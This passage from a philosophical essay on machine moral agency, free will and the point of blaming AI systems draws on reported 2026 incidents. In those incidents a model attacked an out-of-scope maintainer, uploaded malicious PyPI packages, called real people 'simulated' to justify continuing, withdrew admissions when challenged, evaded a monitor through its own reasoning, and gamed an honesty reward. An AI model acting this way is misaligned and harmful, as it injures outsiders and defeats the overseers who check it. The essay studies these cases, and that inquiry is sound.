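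This narrower version is not convincing. If vets had a test for a virus that worked on dogs but not on foxes, they would be wrong to conclude that foxes can catch the disease without the virus. The comparison with Newton does not help either, because his theory makes false predictions about small particles, while a consciousness requirement only leaves some questions about machines unanswered.

The challenge does show that ordinary usage cannot settle the dispute. Until recently, people regarded only humans as moral agents, and humans are both conscious and able to respond to reasons, so nobody had to decide which of the two mattered. Véliz herself suggests that philosophers wrote little about sentience because they could take it for granted.

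The challenge is also a good reason not to make consciousness a practical test of moral agency. Behdadi and Munthe proposed in 2020 that philosophers stop asking whether machines are truly moral agents and ask instead how far to include them in practices that normally assume moral agency. Véliz objects that the original question has practical consequences, since someone else must take responsibility if the machine is not a moral agent. But a court that first had to establish whether a machine was conscious might never get to decide who was responsible.

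### Agents that nobody can wrong

If a machine could be a moral agent without consciousness, it might have duties to people who had none to it. Most philosophers assume that every moral agent is also a moral patient, and Véliz says so in a footnote. Floridi and Sanders call the idea of an agent that is not a patient "utterly unrealistic" because it would require an agent that nothing could affect. They confuse being affected with being wronged. Someone who steals a bicycle affects the bicycle but wrongs only its owner.

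Formosa and colleagues suggest that a machine might have a limited kind of moral agency without being conscious. They compare three toasters. One burns people's hands, and another has a warning light because its designers wanted to prevent burns. The third turns on its light because it has worked out that it ought to warn people. Even the third can do too little to count as a moral agent, but a system that weighed moral considerations well in many kinds of new situations might. They think the most promising design would combine ethical principles supplied by engineers with learning from experience.

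The second step is that only a conscious being can be a moral patient, because a moral patient must be able to experience having its interests promoted or frustrated. A machine could then wrong people even though no one could wrong it, which is the reverse of a baby's position. Powers had also concluded that some computers might be moral agents without being moral patients.

Formosa and colleagues offer this as a possibility worth exploring but do not claim to have established it. They allow that such a machine might only appear to deliberate. They also say that current AI systems are not agents even in the basic sense that a bacterium is, partly because they pursue objectives set by people. That seems too strict, since an employee who pursues her employer's objectives is still an agent.

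Other philosophers would reject the second step. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) lists several theories on which a system could be a moral patient without consciousness, because of its desires, its agency or its potential to perfect its own capacities. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system could be a *person* without sentience if it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good, meaning a view of which ends are worth pursuing. It would then have valid claims on others, though not necessarily the same ones as a human being. They do not think current systems meet these conditions, or that future ones will unless people deliberately build them to.

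They also describe something with a sense of justice but no conception of the good. It would have to justify its conduct to others, but they would owe it no justification in return, because it would have no ends that they could help or hinder. A robot nurse of this kind would owe a patient an honest account of a mistake, but the hospital could replace the robot without owing it an explanation.

Semler's robot would be harder to treat this way, because it has desires and may want its patients to recover for their own sake. If those desires developed into a conception of the good, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would say the robot had claims of its own, while Formosa and colleagues would say it had none unless it was conscious.

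## Whether a designed and trained system can act freely

A machine with its own experiences and desires might still have an excuse that most people lack. Engineers chose what it would learn from and which behaviour to reward, so one could argue that its values are really the engineers' and that it does nothing freely. Improving the machine would not remove this objection, because people would still have designed and trained it.

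### The history of an agent's values

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) observe in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that most arguments against responsible machines name a capacity that robots lack, and that roboticists answer by promising to build it into the next generation. They therefore imagine a robot that has every such capacity. It is conscious, has emotions, can criticise its own values and adopts those it finds best supported by reasons. They argue that it still may not be responsible, because responsibility also depends on how it came to have these capacities and values.

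The idea comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who compares "psychological twins". Ann works twelve hours a day at philosophy because she has come to value it above everything else. Her colleague Beth prefers an easier life, until brainwashers hired by a dean secretly replace her values with a copy of Ann's. Beth then works as hard as Ann and endorses her new values just as sincerely. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their present states of mind are alike in every relevant way.

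On this view, a robot resembles Beth. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) make the stronger claim that products of engineering cannot have the autonomy that moral responsibility requires. They add that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot share joint responsibility either, which rules out Hanson's proposal.

But the brainwashers overrode values Beth already had, and a new robot has none to override. Another of Mele's cases is closer to the robot's. A goddess, Diana, assembles a human embryo atom by atom because she has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie lives an ordinary life and performs the act after careful thought. Philosophers disagree about whether he is responsible. Those who think he is can compare him to the woman assembled by chemists, whose origin did not excuse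 her stealing a car.

Diana also knew what Ernie would do, whereas nobody at Anthropic or AISI planned the attack on the maintainer in July. That difference is less important than it looks. A medicine with an unforeseen side effect can excuse a patient who becomes reckless, because it has damaged his judgement. The important question is therefore how well he can still use his judgement, not who or what affected it.

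The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses a series of such cases to argue that human beings are not responsible either. His Professor Plum commits the same murder in four stories. In the first, neuroscientists control his thoughts from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, a strict community trained him as a child, and in the fourth, ordinary physical causes determine everything he does. Pereboom finds no difference between one story and the next that could make Plum responsible. Anyone who excuses machines because of their design but still blames people needs to identify such a difference.

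Upbringing is the hardest case for distinguishing humans from designed and trained systems. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to feel uncomfortable, reconsiders his goals and ends up a peace activist. They ask whether anyone could imagine this story about a robot. Yet they have already granted their robot the ability to criticise its values and keep the best supported ones, which is roughly what the son did.

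Engineers control how a model develops far more than parents control how a child does. A child has a temperament that nobody chose and picks up ideas from friends and books, while a company can select a model's data, reward the behaviour it wants and retrain the model later. This control could reduce the model's blame. People make allowances for a man who grew up in an isolated sect, but they make fewer as he gets more chances to compare its teaching with other views. The reason is Dennett's distinction between education and brainwashing, which depends on whether the pupil can still think for himself.

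Gudmunsen, who examined whether anyone could design a moral agent, explores an alternative in which artificial organisms evolve the ability to respond to moral reasons. Nobody would choose their values directly, but an experimenter would still choose the world in which they competed. Blind selection is also not obviously a better source of values than a careful teacher.

### Responding to reasons

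Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it. A leading compatibilist account is *Responsibility and Control* (1998), in which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it was their own and was moderately responsive to reasons. Responsiveness has two parts:

- *Receptivity* is recognising reasons. The pattern of what someone recognises must make sense to an outsider, and some of the reasons must be moral.
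- *Reactivity* is acting on the reasons one recognises.

Fischer and Ravizza require much less reactivity to reasons than receptivity to them. Suppose a driver often parks in a space reserved for disabled people. He understands why this is wrong and sees that a large fine is a stronger reason against it than a small one. Neither the wrongness nor a small fine stops him, but a large fine would. This is enough reactivity for Fischer and Ravizza because it shows that he can act on reasons, so others can blame him when he doesn't.

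The process must also be the agent's own. People take ownership of their habits of thought by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets of praise and blame. Children learn this from how others treat them. This view of themselves must be appropriately based on evidence, so a surgeon could not produce it with an implant. Fischer and Ravizza therefore also consider an agent's history, but they do not exclude an agent merely because someone made it.

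A language model would have to show receptivity and reactivity in its work, not just in conversation about ethics. Imagine a model that collects unpaid bills for a company. It should withhold a threatening letter if it learns that the customer's husband died last week, even if the news was in an attachment opened for another purpose. It should not withhold the letter just because the customer is a funeral director. A model that handled many such variations correctly would be responding to the bereavement as a reason, rather than to words associated with death.

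Ownership would be harder to establish, since a developer can train a model to write that it accepts responsibility. It would be better evidence if the model kept a record of its decisions, learned from people's complaints which ones had hurt them, and took more care with similar decisions.

Fischer and Ravizza assess the process that actually produced the action. If a model answers ethical questions by one process and carries out long tasks by another, excellent answers may reveal very little about the process it uses for the tasks.

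### Sampling and choosing

The engineer Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models fail even the compatibilist's test. The argument has four premises:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to its actions is morally responsible.
2. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something *to it*, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
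4. Language models have no such thoughts and cannot regard anything as their own action.

A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room has malfunctioned, but it is not mistaken in the way a person who believed the room was warm would be. Its reading is about temperature only because people use it that way.

Keshet expects some readers to find choice in the randomness of a model's answers. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities, and a program usually draws one token at random. Suppose a model that manages someone's email has two options, "send" and "wait", with scores of 3 and 1. The probability of "send" is

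*e*^(3/*T*) / (*e*^(3/*T*) + *e*^(1/*T*))

where *T* is the sampling temperature, a setting that people can change. The probability is 88% at a temperature of 1 and 73% at a temperature of 2. Raising the temperature makes the model less predictable but no freer, just as drawing beads at random did not make Menace free. Keshet is right about that.

Now suppose the model detects a stranger's medical records in the message, and the scores change to 0 for "send" and 3 for "wait". At a temperature of 1, the probability of sending falls from 88% to 5%. The draw is still just as random. If the model responds to reasons at all, it does so when it computes the scores, and random sampling does not rule that out.

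Keshet's case therefore depends on the fourth premise, which he supports partly by describing how models learn. He says they learn to predict the next token in text written by people, which rewards them for capturing statistical patterns and not for grasping what the words mean. He adds that they do not sample during training. That is true of this first stage, but developers now also reward models for succeeding at tasks, so the models learn from their own sampled attempts. This makes "next-token prediction" an incomplete description of their training, though it doesn't prove that their states mean anything to them.

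Functionalists identify mental states by their causal roles, regardless of what the system is made of. Keshet replies that a system could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. A functionalist can agree, because functionalism also concerns how a system's internal states cause one another. Keshet replies to compatibilists that his own account does not require indeterminism either. In his view, models do not act freely because statistical correlations govern what they do and they never recognise a reason *as* a reason. But a judge might still be weighing the evidence even if a neuroscientist could describe the judge's brain entirely in terms of firing cells.

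His best example concerns commitment. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking one in another conversation, and be unable to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. Researchers can test for this inconsistency, which makes it better evidence than a description of the sampling procedure.

### List and Martela on free will

One system can have several true descriptions, and List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, builds a defence of machine free will on that fact. He sets three conditions, which he takes to be jointly sufficient:

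- *Intentional agency.* The system pursues goals on the basis of beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities.* It sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- *Causal control.* Its intentions make the difference to what it does. Without the intention it would not act, and with the same intention it would also act in other, similar circumstances.

List argues that a system with deterministic circuits can still meet the second condition, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose that two detailed states of a delivery robot's circuits, *a*₁ and *a*₂, both realise the same beliefs and goals. From *a*₁ the robot always takes the bridge, and from *a*₂ it always takes the ferry. Someone who knows every detail of the circuits finds only one possible future. But both routes are possible at the level of beliefs and goals, which is the level at which people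 explain choices.

This can look like mistaking ignorance for freedom. Floridi's spectator, who saw only the columns of a chessboard, thought an orderly game was partly random, and a roulette wheel has alternatives if one ignores enough detail. List therefore attributes free will only to things whose behaviour is best explained by treating them as agents that choose. A fixed rule explains a thermostat or a simple chess program well enough, so he denies that they have free will. He thinks an AI system too complex for such an explanation could have free will, as people do.

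If so, a model might lose its free will once researchers learned to explain it another way. List could reply that explanations in terms of goals would still be better, just as they remain better for people as neuroscience advances. That is plausible, but it would have to be shown for each system.

List observes that judges do not ask whether a defendant entirely controlled how his character formed. If they did, they could never convict anyone. This is a good answer to anyone who demands complete self-creation, but not to Hakli and Mäkelä, who object specifically to the agent having been engineered. List also requires more than free will for responsibility.

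Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, has applied the theory to Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft, and to Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he concluded in 2025 that generative AI meets all three conditions. The Debrief quotes his claim that the "best (and only viable)" way to explain these agents is to attribute goals, alternatives and guiding intentions to them. This kind of freedom is modest, since an agent like Voyager could meet the conditions by deciding to mine iron instead of coal.

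*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* accepts List's conditions as necessary but argues that they amount only to functional autonomy. It argues that strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, and that this ability requires consciousness and emotions such as resentment. The soldier's son had that ability, but he changed because killing had begun to trouble him, so he kept some of his concerns while revising the others. A machine might do the same with values it got from training. Véliz and Semler disagree about whether it would need feelings to do so.

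### The replay of the July incident

Researchers can test whether a system responds to reasons by changing the reasons while keeping the task the same. Järviniemi and colleagues did something close to this at AISI. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work in notes and continue from those. The researchers took Mythos 5's notes from just before it submitted the malicious code, removed wording that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would have consequences for real people. The model then continued its task in a simulation, where it could not harm anyone.

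The researchers did 25 runs at each of nine settings, from no clarifications to all 16. The clarifications did not reduce the rate of attack, and with all 16 in place Mythos 5 continued in every run. When the researchers questioned it separately, it needed about four clarifications, on average, to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they added a section with instructions not to attack and to undo what it had already done, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

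The edited notes still listed the malicious submission among the next steps, which conflicted with the clarifications. Some of Mythos 5's persistence may have come from following that plan. But according to the same notes, the attack would not bring it any closer to the data it was looking for. Mythos 5 therefore disregarded a practical reason as well as a moral one, which is hard to explain as the ruthless pursuit of a goal.

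The explicit order stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, so the process could react to something. That might be enough to meet Fischer and Ravizza's undemanding standard for reactivity. Receptivity is harder to establish, because a system can obey a prohibition without recognising the harm that justifies it.

In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's Opus 5 tried in 1%. When Mythos 5 didn't try, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 usually refrained because the attack was out of scope or harmful. Both models write by sampling tokens, so sampling cannot explain the difference.

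Anthropic's more recent models attacked less, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. English lawyers used to ask whether a defendant would have committed the crime with a policeman at his elbow. If not, he could control himself, but his good behaviour in front of the policeman did not show that he cared about the victim.

### Whether it was weakness of will

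A weak-willed person acts against her own judgement, as when she lights a cigarette while thinking that she shouldn't. The mismatch between Mythos 5's answers and its actions looks similar. But it gave those answers to separate questions, and it may not have made the same judgement while it was attacking. Across the models that continued the attack, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Runs without such reasoning give little evidence that the model acted against its own judgement.

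Järviniemi and colleagues favour a different diagnosis, "motivated reasoning", in which a conclusion's usefulness distorts how the evidence is weighed. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which favoured the answer that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model tested. In 90% of its answers, it cited as evidence a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files.

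In 17% of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer could not be an outsider. The model started from a sound moral premise and used it to justify continuing. This suggests that it partly understood why the attack would be wrong, but that this understanding did not guide its actions.

With all 16 clarifications in its notes, Mythos 5 also became more likely, as the attack went on, to say that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence does not seem to explain this. The researchers had another model review the results of Mythos 5's actions. It judged that the results counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and in favour of a link in one.

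We would call this self-deception in a person, and it would rarely be a full excuse, because people can usually face evidence they would rather ignore. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that allowed the model to finish its tasks, though they lacked the training details to confirm this. If they are right, we would know where the habit came from, just as we know where the mercenary got his values. We would still need to know whether the model could recognise and correct the habit, as he did with his values.

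Three further experiments would help to distinguish the possibilities:

- *Judgement during the task.* The model would have to write down, immediately before each step, whether the step would harm anyone. If it wrote that the attack would injure a real person and attacked anyway, that would be much closer to weakness of will. If it stopped, the earlier runs had probably failed to bring a judgement it could make to bear on its conduct.
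- *Harm without an order.* Some runs would state the harm prominently but give no order, and others would give an equally prominent order but mention no victim. Researchers would delete the old plan from both. A model that stopped only for the order would be obedient, but not responsive to the moral reason.
- *An inconvenient simulation.* The model could finish its task only if a certain person were real, for example because it needed a real customer's consent. Motivated reasoning should now produce bad arguments that a simulated customer was real. If the model still tended to call people simulated, it would have a fixed bias instead.

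The researchers would also have to make each experiment look like ordinary work, because a model that recognised the test might behave well only while it detected signs of being watched.

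## What blaming or correcting a machine can achieve

A judge who sends a burglar to prison may want to give him what he deserves, deter other burglars, keep him out of people's houses, or show the victims that the law is on their side. Only the first aim depends directly on whether he acted freely. People might therefore have good reasons to blame or punish a machine even if nobody settles whether it is free or conscious. Whether they do depends on which of these aims they can still achieve with a machine.

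### Whether a machine can get what it deserves

Retributivists think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did, whether or not this benefits anyone. Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could punish a machine in this way. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It does this knowingly and for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

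A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the army that the aircraft might choose the wrong targets, or the commanding officer if the aircraft really made its own choice. The only remaining candidate is the aircraft, which the army could dismantle or reprogram. Sparrow denies that this would be punishment, because the aircraft cannot suffer, and concludes that it cannot be responsible either.

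That last step is doubtful. A murderer who is content in his cell is no less guilty. Sparrow could answer that the murderer can still suffer in other ways, whereas nothing would hurt the aircraft. But that shows only that punishing the aircraft would be pointless, not that it did nothing wrong.

Suffering may also be too narrow a test. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, mention other ways to harm something, such as frustrating its desires or setting back its interests. They are willing to credit some AI systems with desires but see no reason to think that blame would frustrate them. Deleting a system that wanted to finish its task might frustrate that desire, but then switching off a chess program mid-game would harm it just as much. Retribution is also supposed to make offenders connect their loss with what they did, not just impose the loss.

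Engineers might one day build a weapon that could suffer. It would be a moral patient, so an army could no longer regard its destruction as only a loss of equipment. Sending machines to war would then lose much of its appeal.

### The retribution gap

*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, by the legal scholar John Danaher, focuses more on people's desire to punish than on what machines deserve. In experiments, people punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and they tend to match the penalty to the culprit's guilt even when they say they favour deterrence. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will want to punish the robots or their makers. But Danaher doubts that robots have the states of mind that guilt requires, and the makers will often have been neither reckless nor grossly negligent, so there will often be nobody who deserves the punishment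 people want.

Money does not satisfy the desire for punishment. If a delivery robot kills a child, strict liability or an insurance fund can compensate the parents, but they may still want someone punished for the death. A fine on the manufacturer may not satisfy them either. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished, not just their banks.

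A strict retributivist could say there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this, but he worries about what people will do if their desire to punish goes unsatisfied. They may pick a scapegoat, or lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

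One way to satisfy the desire would be to let people punish the robot, as Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in a BBC comedy, thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher objects that people would be fooling themselves, and that manufacturers would have a motive to build robots that attract the blame. Another would be to hold senior managers responsible for their robots, as armies hold commanders responsible for their troops. Danaher cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Americans executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. Many people still think the verdict was unjust.

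Managers who know the rule in advance are better off than Yamashita, because they can refuse to release a robot they cannot supervise. If they release one that repeatedly mounted the pavement in tests, they are reckless in the ordinary sense, so no new rule is needed. The gap therefore arises only when the makers took proper care. In those cases the desire for retribution may be misplaced, as it would be after a lightning strike. Danaher himself sees an opportunity here for reformers who want criminal law to aim at reducing harm instead of at retribution.

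### Deterrence, reform and protection

Bernd Stahl's *Responsible computers?* reports that many philosophers regard deterrence as the main moral justification for punishment. Deterrence works only on someone who knows about the penalty, can weigh it against the gain, and cares about the result. Stahl says that computers cannot be punished because they lack fear. Fear may not be necessary, since a program could weigh the risk of being switched off without feeling anything. But engineers would have to give the program something to lose, and it would then have a reason to hide its misconduct or to resist being switched off, as the fictional computer HAL did by killing people.

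Concealment is a danger in real machines as well as in films. Anthropic tries to avoid training its models on the reasoning they write out as they work, because it fears they would learn to hide their real thinking. It also found a small sign of reticence when it examined another incident involving Mythos 5. During a hacking exercise, the model had uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, while maintaining that the internet it had reached was simulated. When investigators replayed the incident and asked whether its actions might do real harm, the model acknowledged this in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read.

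Reform looks more promising, because people can alter a machine much more thoroughly than they can alter a person. Altehenger and Menges describe two ways blame could help. A supervisor could read people's complaints and adjust the system's priorities, or the system could learn from the complaints directly. They think a machine might even be easier to reform than a human being, because weakness of will would not stop it from acting on what it had learned, and a well-programmed machine would not respond by blaming somebody else.

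Mythos 5 was harder to correct. Anthropic replayed parts of the PyPI incident with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. The investigators also asked it why it was continuing when it had just admitted some chance of real harm. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in 7%. These results do not refute Altehenger and Menges, because a reminder is not retraining, but they show that a machine can make excuses when challenged, as people do.

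It is also unclear why reform should require blame. An engineer could learn what to fix from a plain error report. An angry complaint also shows how badly someone was hurt, but a calm complaint could include that information too.

Protection is the easiest aim to achieve. Isolation and deletion, two of Floridi and Sanders's three grades of censure, protect people from a dangerous program. But if a hospital runs 200 copies of the same nursing program and one gives a patient a fatal dose, deleting that copy leaves 199 with the same fault, so the hospital has to withdraw them all. That is sensible as a product recall, but it would be unjust as a punishment because the other 199 copies have harmed nobody.

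### Blame for other people to hear

People often blame someone who never hears it, such as a long-dead American slaveholder or a colleague who has left the room. Altehenger and Menges conclude that blame can serve several of its functions even when its target cannot understand it. Their main example is a self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly ahead of pedestrians' safety. By blaming the car, people can discuss what is wrong with its priorities, protest that pedestrians matter, and show one another which standards they hold.

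Expressing a norm in this way can also help a victim. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers before everyone else. A customer who angrily tells it to stop shows the people it has passed over that someone is on their side. It may be important to do this immediately, while the robot's designer is far away.

The examples show that blaming a machine can have these effects, but not that the machine has to be the target. The customer could show as much solidarity by shouting at the manager. The comparison with slaveholders is also weaker than it looks, because slaveholders were responsible for what they did, even though they can no longer hear about it. People do not protest against hurricanes, though Altehenger and Menges can reply that a hurricane, unlike the car, has no priorities to object to. That explains why people can sensibly criticise what the car does,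 but they could equally be criticising a bad design.

Altehenger and Menges also draw on the philosopher Tim Scanlon, who thinks blaming someone means recognising that they have damaged a relationship and changing one's attitude to them accordingly. If a butler neglects the staff rota, his employer may stop trusting him with it. If a program replaces him and searches for bargains online instead of preparing the rota, the household may stop relying on it too. But people also stop relying on a car that won't start on cold mornings. Unlike the car, the program set its own priorities, but the household could respond to both in the same way, without any resentment.

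Victims may want to know why they were harmed, hear an apology from someone who understands what happened, and be sure that it will not happen to anyone else. Engineers can provide that assurance by changing the machine. The machine might explain why it caused the harm, although someone would have to check the explanation. A meaningful apology is harder to provide, because a company can train a system to apologise after every complaint, whether or not it understands what happened.

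### Useful blame and deserved blame

Stahl thinks people can hold a machine responsible for the sake of the social effects, whether or not it meets the usual conditions for responsibility. He calls this *quasi-responsibility*, which links a machine to an outcome so that people can attach sanctions to it. He uses a different word because he admits that computers are not shown to be responsible just because it would be useful if they were.

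Stahl's example is the software a multinational company uses to plan its business. It may put people out of work, but so many people have built it over such a long time that nobody can trace its decisions to individuals. A society could hold the software quasi-responsible and condemn or ban it. People such as the vendor, the managers and the shareholders would then bear the loss. A wheel clamp works in much the same way, since it is attached to the car but puts pressure on the driver. Stahl insists that quasi-responsibility should not excuse human beings and should make it easier to hold them responsible too. But a government could ban the software because of its effects without holding it responsible in any sense.

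Altehenger and Menges also distinguish whether it makes sense to blame a machine from whether the machine is blameworthy. Blaming a machine makes sense if it still serves enough of blame's valuable functions. People then have a reason to blame the machine, though other considerations may outweigh it. Blaming someone who is not blameworthy is normally unfair because blame hurts, but this objection does not apply to a machine if blame does not hurt it.

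This is a real difference between machines and people. Convicting an innocent man to calm an angry town wrongs him, however well it works, whereas condemning a spam filter wrongs nobody if the filter is not a moral patient. But undeserved blame is mistaken even when it hurts nobody, as it would be if historians blamed a long-dead clerk for a theft he did not commit. Altehenger and Menges partly accept this, since they say blame is *fully* appropriate only if its target is blameworthy.

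Undeserved blame may also stop working once people realize it is undeserved. When a toddler bumps his head on a table, his father may smack the "naughty table" to comfort him. This works until the child is old enough to know that tables cannot be naughty. If everyone in the restaurant regarded the robot waiter as a badly designed appliance, an angry speech to it would seem odd, and they would expect the speaker to complain to the manager instead. Blame can therefore be useful for a while even when its target is not blameworthy, but its expressive effects seem to depend on people taking the accusation seriously. Reform and protection do not depend on this, but they can be achieved without blame.

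Blaming a machine may also distract people from a guilty designer or company. Altehenger and Menges agree that this is sometimes reason enough not to blame the machine. They add that in other cases no human will be guilty, or supporting a victim will be more urgent.

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) argue that we should ask how far machines should take part in human practices, rather than whether they are moral agents. They find that philosophers use "moral agency" in so many senses that their disagreements may often be only verbal, and that the dispute gives little guidance to people who have to make decisions. A hospital, for example, could decide without a theory of moral agency that its diagnostic system should supply evidence to an inquiry into a death but have no say in the findings.

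Behdadi and Munthe see difficulties in their own approach. If social usefulness decides who is responsible, people might have to hold infants responsible whenever that was useful. Any criterion that keeps machines out of a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, and one broad enough to include those people may let in machines that do not belong. They call this the demarcation problem and say they do not know how serious it is.

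The obvious reasons not to blame infants are that they do not understand what they have done and that blame would distress them, and both depend on what infants are like. If the hospital's diagnostic system apologised to the dead patient's family, anyone advising them whether to accept the apology would need similar facts about the system. Behdadi and Munthe allow people to consider such capacities when deciding how to treat a machine. Their proposal therefore does not make questions about a machine's capacities unnecessary, but it lets people settle many practical matters first.

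### What Anthropic did after the 2026 incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three cases nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, it found a fourth case, dating from January, in records that its first search had missed. The PyPI incident was the most serious. Fifteen outside systems installed the malicious software before PyPI removed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

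Anthropic first paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended some of the riskier training exercises for several weeks. It also built an automatic monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a human. New rules require outside testers to check that the network is sealed and the task has a solution. Testers must also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model it has no access.

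The changes to training affect future models more than the one that misbehaved. Anthropic has repaired or removed many exercises in which models had excused bad behaviour on the grounds that they were only in a simulation. It is also adding deliberately impossible exercises that reward a model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. In a simulation of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic was not closely tracking the biased reasoning behind the incidents when it trained the newer models, so it attributes their improvement in that respect to independent changes.

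Anthropic also says it was a mistake to leave early exercises of this kind out of the training of the Mythos 5 version it released. It had trained another version with them, but employees found the one without them more usable. It asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents independently. Selected partners kept using Mythos 5 while Anthropic prepared further safety rules for them.

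Nearly all of this would be a normal response to a dangerous product. The questioning of the models comes closest to calling an agent to account. When the investigators challenged another model involved in the incidents, an internal research model, every answer contained at least a partial admission that its reasoning had been biased. In 28% of the answers, it also reversed its earlier conclusion and said that its surroundings were real. Answers like these from a colleague would be the beginning of an apology. But Anthropic collected them by replaying a saved record, and used them with readings of the model's internal activity for diagnosis, not to repair a relationship with the model.

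Some of the other measures treat a model as an agent, though not as a guilty one. People give instructions only to things that can follow them. In one experiment, Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, as long as it gave a valid reason. In every replay from the point where its original target had shut down, the model used the command within four steps. An employer might offer a similar way out to workers who cut corners because they think they aren't allowed to report that a job is impossible. This kind of correction relies on the model understanding its options, but it does not require the model to deserve anything.

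At the other extreme, Anthropic had corrected an earlier model, Mythos Preview, during its training in February. The model had begun to game a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a copy saved before the habit appeared, and changed the exercises. The model did not have to understand or regret anything, and no one could reform a person this way.

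Even so, repairing these models differs from repairing ordinary equipment, because their explanations can mislead the people and systems that inspect them. Anthropic ran the record of the PyPI incident through a monitor built on another Claude model. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

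## Whether blaming machines reduces the blame on people: experiments and law

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center drew up a priority list for Covid vaccines. Only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians received doses, although some administrators and people working from home were on the list. When at least 100 residents protested, the hospital's leaders apologised and blamed the mistake on "very complex algorithms". Joo's *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine* uses the case to show how people in charge might scapegoat a machine.

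Johnson and other critics of machine moral agency worry that blaming machines will reduce the blame on people. Whether they are right depends partly on psychology, since people who blame a company's software may or may not forgive the company. It also depends on the law, which can hold a company liable regardless of what the public thinks.

### When people blame machines

*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies of what leads people to see a machine as a moral agent. It found that humanlike behaviour makes this more likely. The machine's appearance, the observer's age, the culture and the setting, such as a military operation, can also affect this judgement. Together, the studies suggest that people credit machines with "partial" moral agency.

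Psychologists have only recently developed a direct measure of this perception, so the review also relies on indirect signs such as blame. These can mislead, since someone who blames the rain for a ruined picnic does not think the rain did wrong. Similarly, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy found that people divided responsibility between a driver and a car's AI warning system, but not between a driver and a purely mechanical one, even though they regarded both systems as mere tools. A high blame rating is therefore weak evidence that people consider a machine a moral agent, but such ratings can still show whether blaming the machine reduces the blame on the humans involved.

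### Blame that has to add up to 100%

Joo tested whether people blame humans less when they see a mind in the machine. In the first study, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, including one about a photo service that labelled Black people as gorillas. They rated the AI's ability to plan, feel emotions and so on from 1 to 7, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point in the rating, the AI's share of responsibility was about 3.8 percentage points higher and the company's was about 3 percentage points lower. The programmer's and the government's shares did not fall significantly.

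The method made some shift of this kind unavoidable, although it looks like the protection that critics fear. If four shares must add up to 100% and the AI's share rises by ten points, the other three must lose ten points between them.

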